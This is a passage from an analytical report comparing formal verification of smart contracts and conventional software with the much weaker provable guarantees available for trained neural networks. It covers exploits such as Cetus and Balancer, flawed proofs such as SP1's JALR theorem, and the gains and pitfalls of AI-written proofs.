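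Public competitions reinforced the emphasis on average performance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits published data sets with driving much of the field's progress, and gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In ImageNet's 2012 competition, the winning neural network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The improvement was easy to understand, and researchers could measure it without defining a cat or a bicycle. The method worked so well that researchers had good reason to continue with it, and a higher score gave a paper an obvious claim to publication.

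The National Academies report, written by a committee that Pappas chaired, concluded that developers of machine learning and developers of safety-critical systems differ in their norms, governance and culture. It called for changes in research and training, and for less attention to an algorithm's performance in isolation. The committee included both machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, so the conclusion did not come from only one of the two professions. However, it is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how much culture slowed verification.

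### Python and fast experiments

Most machine-learning researchers program in Python, which makes it quick to try an idea and change it. DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that this was why she had written her own chat-moderation program, which uses machine learning, in Python. A faster program would have taken longer to write, and she could buy more computing power instead.

Python programmers also have less contact with formal guarantees. In *The Great Security Update*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, the verification expert Kathleen Fisher explains that a Java compiler proves a simple property of every program it accepts, for example that the program will not try to add a number to a function. Without a separate checking tool, Python programmers normally see such an error only when the faulty line runs.

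Machine learning also tolerates a good deal of variation in its results. Cordeiro and colleagues cite research in which repeating the same training run on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9 percentage points. A machine-learning team can often accept such variation and keep the best network, whereas an Ethereum client that gave a different answer from the others even once would be faulty.

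Still, Python is a weak explanation for the lack of proofs about neural networks. The reference implementation of Ethereum's Beacon Chain is in Python, and Cassez and colleagues verified much of it by translating it into Dafny. Translating a vision network's Python code equally carefully would not reduce the millions of weights the verifier has to handle.

### Two meanings of the same property

Cordeiro and colleagues trace the separation between programming-language and machine-learning research to the traditional view that machine learning is for problems without a known algorithm. If a program is learned from data, a specification may seem unnecessary.

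They argue that robustness undermines this view. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers. Almost none of the altered images are in the training data, so someone has to state the robustness requirement separately. Once both communities started working on robustness, they used different methods and sometimes different requirements.

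A machine-learning researcher typically turns a requirement into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. For the requirement that the correct label's score $f_c$ should be at least as high as another label's score $f_j$, a natural choice is

$$L=\max(0,\;f_j-f_c)$$

The loss is zero when the requirement holds and grows as the violation gets worse. Suppose training samples 1,000 altered pictures, with a loss of 0 on 999 of them and 0.5 on the other. The average loss is 0.0005, which looks excellent, but to a verifier the one violation makes the requirement false. Even an average of zero would not show that the requirement holds for pictures that training did not sample.

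Training and verification may also use different definitions of "robust". One definition limits how far the scores may move, and another requires the label to stay the same. Suppose two labels score 0.51 and 0.49, and a small change to the picture swaps those scores. Each score has moved by only 0.02, so the network satisfies a limit of 0.05 even though its label has changed. A team that trains for the limit on movement and then verifies the label is checking a requirement it did not train for. Cordeiro and colleagues report that such mismatches occur in published work, and they want a single language from which software would generate both the training loss and the verifier's query.

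Their review suggests that programming-language researchers had also paid too little attention to neural networks. It lists five features that tools should have, including a rigorous semantics, checkable proofs and support for training. In 2025 no tool had all five. But the cultural explanation is limited, because α,β-CROWN, the verifier that settled the most questions, had none of these features that programming-language specialists wanted.

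*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes a wider separation. It assigns the problem to four communities: specialists in human interaction with AI, machine-learning theorists, developers of large models, and formal-methods researchers. According to the report, researchers from these communities are only beginning to address the problem, each from their own perspective.

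### What practitioners know about proof

The evidence is mostly indirect for the familiar complaint that machine-learning practitioners have never learned what formal methods can do. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed practitioners online about security and privacy and found relatively low awareness of both, but the survey was not about formal methods. People can know one field without the other, so a practitioner who knows little about data-protection techniques may still have taken a course in logic.

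*The expert survey on formal method* (Garavel, 2020), which put 30 questions to 130 specialists, includes the observation that formal methods courses were shrinking at many universities, probably because people considered them too difficult. A shortage of courses would affect future contract developers as much as future machine-learning engineers, so it cannot explain a difference between the two groups. According to the same passage, companies were also reassigning many engineers with expertise in formal methods to artificial intelligence, so if this is right, AI companies were gaining people who knew about proofs.

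The remaining evidence is testimony from individuals. In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) told an audience in Amsterdam that the machine-learning community "focuses on performance" and that the use of certification was lagging behind the growing complexity of models. As an Oxford verification researcher who has worked on neural networks since at least 2017, she knows both communities, but she also has an interest in wider use of her methods. The host of Cognitive Revolution, who has followed AI closely for years, said in late 2025 that until recently he had either not heard of formal methods or had only a primitive understanding of them. He is only one person, a podcaster with some experience of web programming, so his admission is weak evidence about the people who train networks.

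But at least some people inside a leading AI company knew about formal verification by 2022 and were interested in it for conventional software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, works at Anthropic and helps to maintain Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs against properties the programmer has stated. His doubts about proofs for AI concern biology, physics and competition from machine learning, and do not come from unfamiliarity with specifications. DasSarma, also at Anthropic, explained formal verification to 80,000 Hours and hoped to see more of it in the computer systems that protect a model from thieves, since a file of a few gigabytes can cost millions of dollars to produce.

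To show that machine-learning engineers are less aware of formal verification than contract developers are, a survey would have to ask both groups the same questions and compare people with similar experience. Without that comparison, low awareness among machine-learning engineers might only reflect low awareness among programmers in general.

### The rest of the software industry

Programmers in general seldom use formal methods. Wayne (2019), who teaches formal specification, writes in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that this is true even of most people who work on high-assurance software, such as code for aircraft and medical devices. These engineers did not learn to judge their work by ImageNet or average accuracy, so the habits of machine learning cannot be why they avoid proofs. Cost and difficulty are more likely reasons.

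Even organisations with money and expertise sometimes verify a model of their software rather than the software itself. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* quotes the developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what. They proved properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, but wrote the version that customers use in Rust and tested the two against each other. They considered writing the production version in Lean too, but decided against it partly because few developers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and finding a fault might require expertise in both Lean and C. Training and habits do affect verification, but they affect it in conventional software as well.

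Machine-learning researchers did not ignore proof either. From about 2018, they developed certified training, which uses guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs during training to make the finished network easier to prove robust. The research behind α,β-CROWN appeared at the field's own conferences. Kwiatkowska's lecture cites theoretical papers on robust learning that her group published in 2019 and 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious of these conferences, and another team's 2023 NeurIPS paper on provable bounds for networks. Researchers may have been rewarded more for performance, but they could still publish theorems about robustness.

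A general lack of money is an even less convincing reason. DasSarma said in 2022 that scaling up a large language model required hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, many times the Ethereum Foundation's verification budget. AI companies spent on computing because it reliably produced better models. They could have spent a small part of that money on proofs about trained networks, but it is far from clear what proofs it would have bought.

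### People who worked on both sides

A few researchers have applied the same training in both fields, so comparing their results gives a rough way to separate the effect of knowledge from the difficulty of the problem. The clearest case is David Dill, who in 2017 co-authored *Reluplex*, the verifier for aircraft networks, and Certigrad, a project that used Lean to verify software for training networks. He then helped build the Move Prover for smart contracts. The Move Prover could check all of Diem's core code in minutes, whereas *Reluplex* sometimes failed to finish on a tiny aircraft network.

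Clark Barrett, known for the SMT solver cvc5, also co-wrote *Reluplex* and, in 2020, the first paper on the Move Prover. Both men understood formal methods when they worked on neural networks. The comparison is imperfectly controlled, because Meta employed a team to build the Move Prover and the Move language had been designed to make verification easier. But those advantages mostly explain why contracts were easier to verify or why someone paid for the work, and they do not suggest a gap in the researchers' training.

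David Dalrymple moved in the other direction. The Gradient Podcast's *Davidad Dalrymple* lists him as a co-inventor of Filecoin, a cryptocurrency that pays people to store data, and as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. There he set up the Safeguarded AI programme, which is based on the same idea as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, of which he is the lead author. ARIA allocated £59 million to the programme, much more than the Ethereum Foundation's $20 million. Fisher, the verification expert on the podcast, was due to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

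In late 2026 Barrett joined Ilya Sergey at &Truth, a company that, according to Fonseca, plans to use Lean to prove AI-generated software correct. Sergey previously led the design of Scilla, a smart-contract language intended to make proofs easier. The two have brought experience from smart contracts to AI, but the programs they plan to verify are ordinary code, and a proof can be structured around its instructions and functions.

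The four careers show that specialists could carry their expertise between the fields. When Dalrymple, Barrett and Sergey applied theirs to AI's newer problems, they looked for explicit models and conventional programs to reason about, much like the ones that had made proofs possible in cryptocurrency. But four careers cannot show what thousands of specialists might have achieved with trained networks, or what networks machine-learning researchers would have built if they had valued proofs from the beginning.

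## The objection that cryptocurrency has verified less than it seems

So far, this report has relied on cryptocurrency's best examples of verification, such as Ethereum's deposit contract and Diem's core code. Few contracts have been verified as thoroughly. In 2025 thieves took hundreds of millions of dollars from contracts that specialists had reviewed several times, in one case with a proof tool. A skeptic could say that the report compares cryptocurrency's best-verified code with ordinary machine-learning products.

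### How much code anyone has specified

*A Survey of Smart Contract Formal Specification and Verification* (Tolmach, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 202 papers and reported that the vast majority of smart contracts had no formal specification. A contract without one has no formally stated properties to prove. Nobody seems to have published a percentage since, but *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) still calls rigorous verification of contracts "extremely challenging" in practice.

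The security firm Least Authority writes in *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) that its clients don't always have a complete specification and that their code is often still changing. To guarantee anything about the deployed program, an auditor must also justify the link between the specification, the model and the code, and an audit of a few weeks rarely leaves time for that. The firm therefore uses proof tools mainly to look for bugs. It also sells manual reviews, so it has some interest in this conclusion. But Certora, which sells a proof tool, concedes part of it. Its *5 Myths about Formally Verifying Smart Contracts* (2022) describes defining the right properties as a greater problem than computing time.

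The tools also give wrong results. Bartoletti and Lipparini give the example of a small bank contract and the property that a withdrawal never changes the credit of any other customer. The property is false, though it looks obviously true because the withdrawal code changes only one customer's credit. The bank sends the money by calling the customer's own contract, which can call a second contract that makes a deposit, raising its own credit before the withdrawal finishes. Certora's tool reported the property as true. Solidity's checker returned "unknown" with one solver and "false" with another, without a counterexample.

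An announced proof may also cover less than the announcement claims. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and Nethermind had used Lean to verify the entire core of SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM. The announcement listed 62 instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. These were 40 of the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions (Nethermind's share), 7 of the 10 that control which instruction runs next, and 4 of the 11 that use memory.

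Three of the missing instructions had no theorem. The theorems for six others, which load data from memory, depended on steps marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Four of those six also had the wrong specification, which described loading one byte instead of two or four. Another theorem had a complete proof but proved nothing about the instruction, because a copying error had left it assuming that a number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. The instruction was correct, and a real proof was easy once someone had removed the error.

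The last of the eleven, a jump instruction called JALR, had a real bug. JALR should add two numbers, set the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jump to that address. SP1 skipped the second step. If the sum was 1,001, SP1 should have jumped to 1,000, but it kept 1,001 and rejected it because it is not a multiple of four. The theorem about JALR applied only when the original sum was a multiple of four, which excluded every case where the bug mattered. A standard test suite exposed the bug. An attacker could not have used it to certify a false result, but might have used it to crash the system.

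### Code outside the proof

The exchange Cetus lost $223 million on May 22, 2025, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. Cetus runs on Sui, a blockchain whose developers write contracts in a dialect of Move. Dedaub's *$200M Cetus AMM Hack* explains that Move stops a program if an addition or multiplication produces too large a number, but not if a left shift does. A left shift moves a number's binary digits to the left and discards any that no longer fit.

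Cetus used a left shift to multiply a number $n$ by $2^{64}$ in a 256-bit space, which is safe only if $n<2^{192}$. A library function was supposed to check this, but it compared $n$ with $2^{256}-2^{192}$, a much larger number. The equivalent mistake on a four-digit display would be to allow any number up to 9,000 before multiplying by ten, when the limit is 999. The number 1,003 would pass the check, become 10,030, and appear as 0030.

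The result determined how many tokens an investor had to pay for a share of a pool. The attacker requested a share so large that $n$ was just above $2^{192}$, so almost nothing remained after the shift. By Dedaub's figures, the correct payment was about $3\times10^{25}$ units of the token, but the contract charged one unit. The attacker then exchanged the share for the pool's real tokens.

Three firms had audited Cetus's code. One of them, OtterSec, had found a missing overflow check in an earlier version for another blockchain, and the developers had fixed it. They then introduced the faulty check when they moved the code to Sui. The last audit ended about six weeks before the theft. Its report, Lee and Hwang's *CetusProtocol* (2025), lists nothing more serious than three informational findings. Dedaub suggests that the library may have been outside the auditors' scope.

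Dedaub does not mention any formal specification or proof of the function, so Cetus is not a known case of verified code failing. It may be the best example of a theft that verification would have prevented. The specification is short. If the function reports no overflow, its result must equal $n\cdot2^{64}$. The input $n=2^{192}$ is a counterexample, because it passes the check and produces zero. An SMT solver should find a counterexample quickly. On May 30, eight days after the theft, Blackshear (2025) announced in *Sui Prover* that a proof tool was available to all Sui developers.

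Sometimes only part of a program is verified, and the bug is in the rest. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, supports formal verification, but his essay *What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (2026) lists several of its failures. They come from a compiler and a family of cryptographic libraries called libcrux, not from smart contracts. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's code for digital signatures produced different keys on different computers from the same input. The fault was in an unverified routine for processors that lack a particular instruction. In another case, a verified decryption function correctly reported an error when a message was malformed, but the unverified code around it mishandled the error and crashed.

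Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), which describes both bugs, accuses libcrux's makers of overselling their proofs. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for the makers that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The makers also began revising their documentation to state libcrux's guarantees more precisely. Both sides can be right, because an error outside the proof is not evidence that the proof was wrong. Still, knowing where the error was does little to help a customer whose keys don't work.

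Zero-knowledge certificates are also called "proofs", which causes further confusion. In 2026 the developers of Zcash, a currency that hides payment details, repaired a bug that could have let someone create counterfeit coins. Because the payments are hidden, the developers could not rule out that someone had already used the bug. As Bankless explains, a certificate shows that a transaction followed the system's rules, but not that the rules were right. Formal verification would have to establish that separately.

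### True theorems that missed the bug

The exchange Balancer had commissioned formal verification before it was hacked. On November 3, 2025, attackers took more than $125 million from its pools and from copies of them run by other projects, according to BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026). The victims reportedly recovered about $45 million.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) traces the theft to a single rounding step. When a trader asked to take out an amount of a token, the pool multiplied that amount by a conversion rate, rounded the result down when it should have rounded up, and used it to calculate the trader's payment. At a hypothetical rate of 1.1, a trader who takes out 9 units receives 9.9 units of value, but the pool counts only 9, an error of about 9%. For a trader who takes out 9,000,009 units, the error is less than one part in ten million.

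The programmers knew about the rounding and predicted in a code comment that its impact would be minimal. This was true when the pool was full, but the attackers first withdrew almost everything, using a feature that let them briefly owe the pool its own shares. They then traded tiny amounts so that rounding errors lowered the value of a share, and paid back the shares they owed at the lower price.

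Auditors had come close to finding this. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the company's reviewers reported the same weakness in a related type of pool in 2021, but could not determine whether it was exploitable. In 2022 they reviewed the pools that were later robbed, but the mathematical library was explicitly out of scope.

Certora had also examined Balancer's stable pools in 2022 and proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded supply and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Neither property limits rounding in a trade, so the attackers could rob the pools without violating either. Certora had replaced some of the pools' arithmetic with a simpler approximation to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small errors that build up.

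Certora names two properties that would have exposed the bug. One is that a trader who swaps one token for another and back never ends up with more than they started with. The other is that no operation reduces the value of a share, which is close to what Baek proved about a Uniswap pool. Both are easy to state but may be hard to prove. For Balancer's next version, Certora proved the rule about swapping back only for a simplified pool and relied on tests for the rest, because the full system was too complex for its tool.

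A specification can also be too weak to say anything about the code. Certora's 2022 article gives the example "if $x=5$, then $x>0$", which is true whatever the program does. Or it can be wrong. In February 2026 Symbolic Software described such an error in libcrux's specification of a function that expands compressed numbers. The official standard multiplies the input $y$ by 3,329, divides by $2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, which gives

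$$\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor$$

The specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. The 1,664 belongs in the reverse operation, which divides by 3,329. With $d=4$ and $y=0$, the specification gives $\lfloor1664/16\rfloor=104$, but the right answer is 0. The program was correct, so no sound proof could have shown that it met this specification.

### Wrong assumptions about the surroundings

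Some proofs fail in practice because a premise about the world outside the program is false. Buterin cites CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, as one example. In 2011 researchers found that it could generate an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a field that holds only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's formal semantics omitted this limit because its developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would catch out-of-range numbers.

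Hardware makes such assumptions harder to check. Someone who measures a chip's power consumption closely enough can sometimes work out a secret key, even if the code is correct. Researchers have proved that some designs resist these attacks, but the proofs rely on a mathematical model of the attacker. One model limits the number of points in the circuit that the attacker can observe. But as Buterin explains, a real signal may depend on how the value at a single point changes, which reveals something about both the old and new values. An attacker who stays within the limit can then learn more than the model allows.

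Contracts that depend on a price feed or an outside signer make similar assumptions. Runtime Verification describes how a contract used by KelpDAO released tokens worth $292 million while working as designed. The contract paid out whenever its only designated signer confirmed a message from another blockchain, and attackers compromised that signer. A proof that the contract paid only on the signer's approval would still have been valid. A formal model of the whole arrangement, in which any signer might turn dishonest, would have shown that one stolen key was enough to empty the contract.

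### What share of the losses proofs could have prevented

The largest thefts mostly involve keys and people. Trail of Bits classes the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025 as a failure of operational security, meaning how an organisation protects its keys and approves payments. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, put total losses for that year at more than $2.2 billion by November, which leaves about $700 million for everything except Bybit. Even if every other theft had exploited a contract bug, proofs about contracts could have prevented only about a third of those losses.

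Cetus and Balancer together lost about $350 million, or 16% of the total. The case for Cetus, which alone accounts for 10%, is stronger because the faulty function was short and the right specification was obvious. A reasonable estimate for 2025 is therefore between a tenth and a third, although the total is rough and one theft dominates it.

This need not conflict with the research that Bartoletti and Lipparini cite, which attributes the vast majority of losses from real attacks to logical errors in contracts. That research concerns attacks on contracts, and a theft like Bybit's hardly fits that description. Without Bybit, Cetus and Balancer account for about half of the remaining losses.

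The share for 2026 will probably be much lower. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A proof about a smart contract doesn't protect against this kind of attack. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the hackers had prepared for months, partly by holding sham job interviews.

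Loss figures also leave out thefts that verification may have prevented. Certora's 2022 article describes a bug in Trident, an exchange whose pools should hold money if and only if someone owns shares in them. Certora's tool found a way to break this rule, and the developers fixed the code before releasing it. Nobody can say how much a thief would have taken. The article also reports that the developers of MakerDAO, a large lending system, used the tool after the system's release to discover that its foundational invariant did not always hold.

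### The cryptography beneath the proofs

Even a correct proof about a blockchain usually assumes that its cryptographic algorithms are secure. The vote-counting argument for consensus, for example, assumes that nobody can forge a participant's signature. A single forger could produce all the votes for two conflicting decisions, and the signed messages would be false evidence against honest participants. A token contract has the same weakness, because it would accept a forged payment from Alice's account as genuine.

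Cryptographers make the assumption explicit by proving a reduction, which shows that anyone who breaks the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Buterin gives an example from Signal, the messaging app. Two people who want to agree on a secret key exchange the numbers $g^a$ and $g^b$, keep $a$ and $b$ to themselves, and both calculate $g^{ab}$. The hard problem, known as DDH, is to tell $g^{ab}$ from a random number of the same kind after seeing only $g^a$ and $g^b$. A theorem in Lean states that, for an eavesdropper who only listens,

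$$\text{advantage against Signal's key exchange}\;\le\;\text{advantage against DDH}$$

Here "advantage" measures how much better than guessing someone can do. If the right-hand side is negligible, so is the left. If somebody finds a fast way to solve DDH, the inequality will still be true, but it will no longer guarantee security. Lean cannot rule this out, because nobody has proved that DDH is hard. The evidence that it is hard is that many capable people have tried to solve it and failed.

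That kind of evidence became less reassuring on December 5, 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

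Bitcoin's price fell sharply, but the companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that Bitcoin or Ethereum uses. If they do, proofs that depend on those signatures will lose their practical value until the networks switch to other signature schemes. Switching would also require a lot of new code, which could contain bugs. The errors in libcrux's signature code and in its specification both involved algorithms from the newer standards.

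### What an incomplete proof is worth

The objection is right that most contracts have no proof and that verification has not made cryptocurrency safe for its users. But none of the thefts described here involved code that violated a property someone had correctly proved. In each case, either nobody had proved anything about the faulty part, the theorem was about something else, or the attackers bypassed the code.

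Proofs about individual components are also much stronger than any available for a large trained network. The theorem about SP1's addition instruction covers every pair of 64-bit numbers, about $3\times10^{38}$ pairs. It relies on other assumptions, including that the machinery linking one instruction to the next is correct, but Gunton could list them from the source code. By comparison, each GPT-2 certificate that Zhang and colleagues produced covers only tiny changes to one short input.

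The failures were also specific enough to repair. Succinct corrected JALR in its next release, and Certora could state Balancer's missing property in one sentence. When a large language model gives harmful advice, its developers can retrain it and test it again, but they have no theorem whose assumptions they can check to find out what went wrong.

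## Whether AI-written proofs have changed the comparison

Formal verification used to take a lot of work because experts had to write the proofs by hand. The usual example is seL4, the small central program, or kernel, of an operating system. Its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about half a working day per line. Verifying Ethereum's deposit contract took about a third of a day per line, which suggests that contracts took less work mainly because they were shorter.

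Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) argued that AI would change the economics of formal verification. Language models make mistakes, but a proof assistant rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again, so most mistakes only cause delay. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the turning point to the leading models of late 2025. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days in September 2026, a task that mathematicians had expected to take years. By October, AI agents had proved every theorem in VeriContest, a collection of programming problems with formal specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a median of three minutes and about a dollar per theorem.

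In the earlier illustrative calculation, a proof costing \$300,000 was worth buying for a contract that held at least \$30 million. If the price fell to \$3,000, a proof would be worth buying for any contract that held at least \$300,000, which would include many more contracts. The shop with the recommendation network would still gain almost nothing from a proof.

### Ordinary software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by using small test programs to run each library on enormous numbers of generated inputs.

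The team covered 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude proved that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a failed internal check, or a memory-safety error such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test.

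Some libraries had bugs that made the claim false, including some that had gone undetected for years. Claude patched the bugs before completing the proofs, so for those libraries the theorem applies to the patched version.

The theorems also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Most personal computers and servers use other chips, for which a compiler produces different machine code. Leip (2026) says in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the common x86 instruction set is notably harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's team presented what it believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 Linux program of a widely used kind. This team, too, combined leading AI models with expert guidance.

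*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of Anthropic's project in its title, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines, none of which a person has to read.

These libraries have no gas limit, and their developers did not write them with proofs in mind. AI has therefore reduced the advantage of smart contracts over other conventional software. But Claude proved much less about each library than engineers had proved about seL4 or the deposit contract. For example, an image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy the theorem. The team could use the same kind of specification for all 123 libraries because it does not describe what each library is supposed to do.

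### Deployed contracts

AI agents have proved more about smart contracts. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had agents verify 35 real contracts totaling 11,146 lines of source code. These include core contracts of the exchange Uniswap and the lending systems Morpho and Compound. The researchers kept detailed records for nine of the contracts, which average about 900 lines, or nine times the length of the deposit contract. For each of the nine, the agents spent one to five hours preparing the specification and then six to 35 hours on the proof. Four of the nine proofs needed no human input after the initial prompt.

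For each contract, an agent first completed a readable specification in a language called Stele. It then proved in Lean that the compiled program follows the specification for any call and any starting state. This means that, unless the program runs out of gas, the program and the specification either both succeed, with the same final accounts and returned data, or both cancel the call. For one token, the researchers also proved that the specification keeps the sum of the balances equal to the total supply after deployment and after every call. Because the compiled program follows the specification, it keeps them equal too.

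The agents could also reuse their work. After one contract's source code changed, an agent took less than two hours to repair a proof that had originally taken 18 hours. Retraining a neural network leaves much less of an old proof to reuse.

A mistake in a Stele specification cannot lead to a false theorem about the program, because the proof fails if the two differ. But they can share a mistake, because an automatic translator drafts the specification from the contract's source code. A specification drafted from the faulty token that let Alice create 10 tokens by paying herself would contain the same fault, and an agent could prove that the program follows it. The bug would be found only when someone tried to prove that the balances add up to the supply. The method also does not model gas costs, so it cannot guarantee that a withdrawal has enough gas to finish.

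Attempting a proof can expose bugs that an ordinary review misses. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that leading models often missed bugs when they reviewed the program that executes transactions on the Monad blockchain, but found them when they had to construct Rocq proofs about the code. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a developer describes approving AI-written Lean theorems on a phone and producing 200 to 600 changes a day.

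Vitalik Buterin made the general case for such work in an essay of May 18, 2026. *AI + Formal Verification*, a summary for programmers, gives the essay's title as *A shallow dive into formal verification*. Bankless reports that Buterin expects AI-assisted verification to help developers find bugs before attackers can use them, while some people expect AI to find bugs so quickly that secure code becomes impossible. AI-assisted verification would also let developers write fast, low-level code that is hard to read, then prove that it matches a simpler specification. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* adds that he would divide software into a highly secure, verified core and less important parts confined to sandboxes, which limit the damage those parts can do.

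This argument is strong for properties that people know how to state, because an attacker needs only one bug and a proof can rule out a class of bugs. But Buterin also warns that a proof may omit a critical assumption or a part of the real system that an attacker can reach. AI-written proofs would not have prevented the Balancer theft if its developers had still asked only for the two properties Certora proved in 2022, since the theft violated neither.

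### Models that do not match the code

An AI system can write a formal model of a program, a specification and a proof, but a proof assistant fully checks only the proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported that Claude had formalized one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean, and produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but point out that a Lean version of a program written in another language is only Claude's interpretation of it. If Claude leaves out how the program handles an error, every proof may still succeed.

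The SysMoBench benchmark tests such interpretations on eleven real systems. An AI model reads a system's source code and describes the system's behavior in a formal language such as TLA+. Testers record the real system running and divide the recording into steps. The description passes a step if the same action from the same starting state leads to the same result in both the description and the recording. According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on this comparison and 41% on invariants written by experts. These averages date from before July 2026, so newer models may do better.

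The benchmark's developers had noticed the problem when they asked Claude to describe Etcd, a data store that uses the Raft consensus protocol. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+* reports that Claude's description looked polished and passed the model checker, but it resembled the specification in the original Raft paper and had little to do with the details of Etcd.

Tolmach and Klaus give another example from ZooKeeper, a system that helps groups of servers coordinate. ZooKeeper's code keeps only each server's latest vote, but an AI-written model kept the old votes too. Suppose three servers are choosing between X and Y. One votes for X, another votes for Y, and the third votes for X and then switches to Y. The code counts one vote for X and two for Y. If the model counts every vote it has kept, X and Y each have two votes from three servers, so both have a majority. A proof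 about this model would not apply to ZooKeeper, and a bug found in the model might not exist in the real system.

Developers can reduce this risk with a mechanical translator whose rules have been proved correct. With less effort, they can run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Proofs about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries and the 35 contracts, don't require translating the source code. As Keles notes, they still depend on a model of the machine and, for a Linux program, of the operating system. For contracts, researchers can check the machine model against Ethereum's official tests.

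### Theorems that do not mean what someone intended

A model can also translate a claim into a theorem with a different meaning. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested AI systems that translate mathematical reasoning into Lean. They took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had judged correct, altered each one to make it false, and checked whether the translations were false too. One altered step claimed that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. The right answer is 45, because $3^{x+2}=9\cdot3^x$. Kimina, a model trained for such translations, produced the statement

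$$\forall x\in\mathbb{N}:\quad 3^x=5\;\Rightarrow\;3^{x+2}=51$$

The symbol $\mathbb{N}$ restricts $x$ to the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so $3^x$ takes values such as 1, 3, 9 and 27, but never 5. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only if A can hold while B fails. Here A is $3^x=5$, which never holds, so the statement is true and Lean accepts a proof of it. Lean would also accept a proof that $3^{x+2}=52$ under the same assumption.

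If $x$ can be any real number, the condition has a solution, $x=\log_3 5\approx1.465$. This makes $3^{x+2}$ equal to 45, so the claim that it is 51 is false, as it should be. Kimina did use real numbers when it translated the original, correct step. The faulty theorem about SP1 was also empty because it assumed that a number was both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

Cornish and colleagues tested four specialised translators, and all of them often turned false steps into provable statements. Those best at translating correct steps did so most often. This is probably a side effect of training them to produce provable Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, made the error much less often. Software can catch some of these errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes automatic checks, including one for theorems that are true only because their conditions can never all be met,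 and reports that the checks found mistakes that every AI judge had missed. A theorem can pass these checks and still misstate the original claim, for example by covering fewer values.

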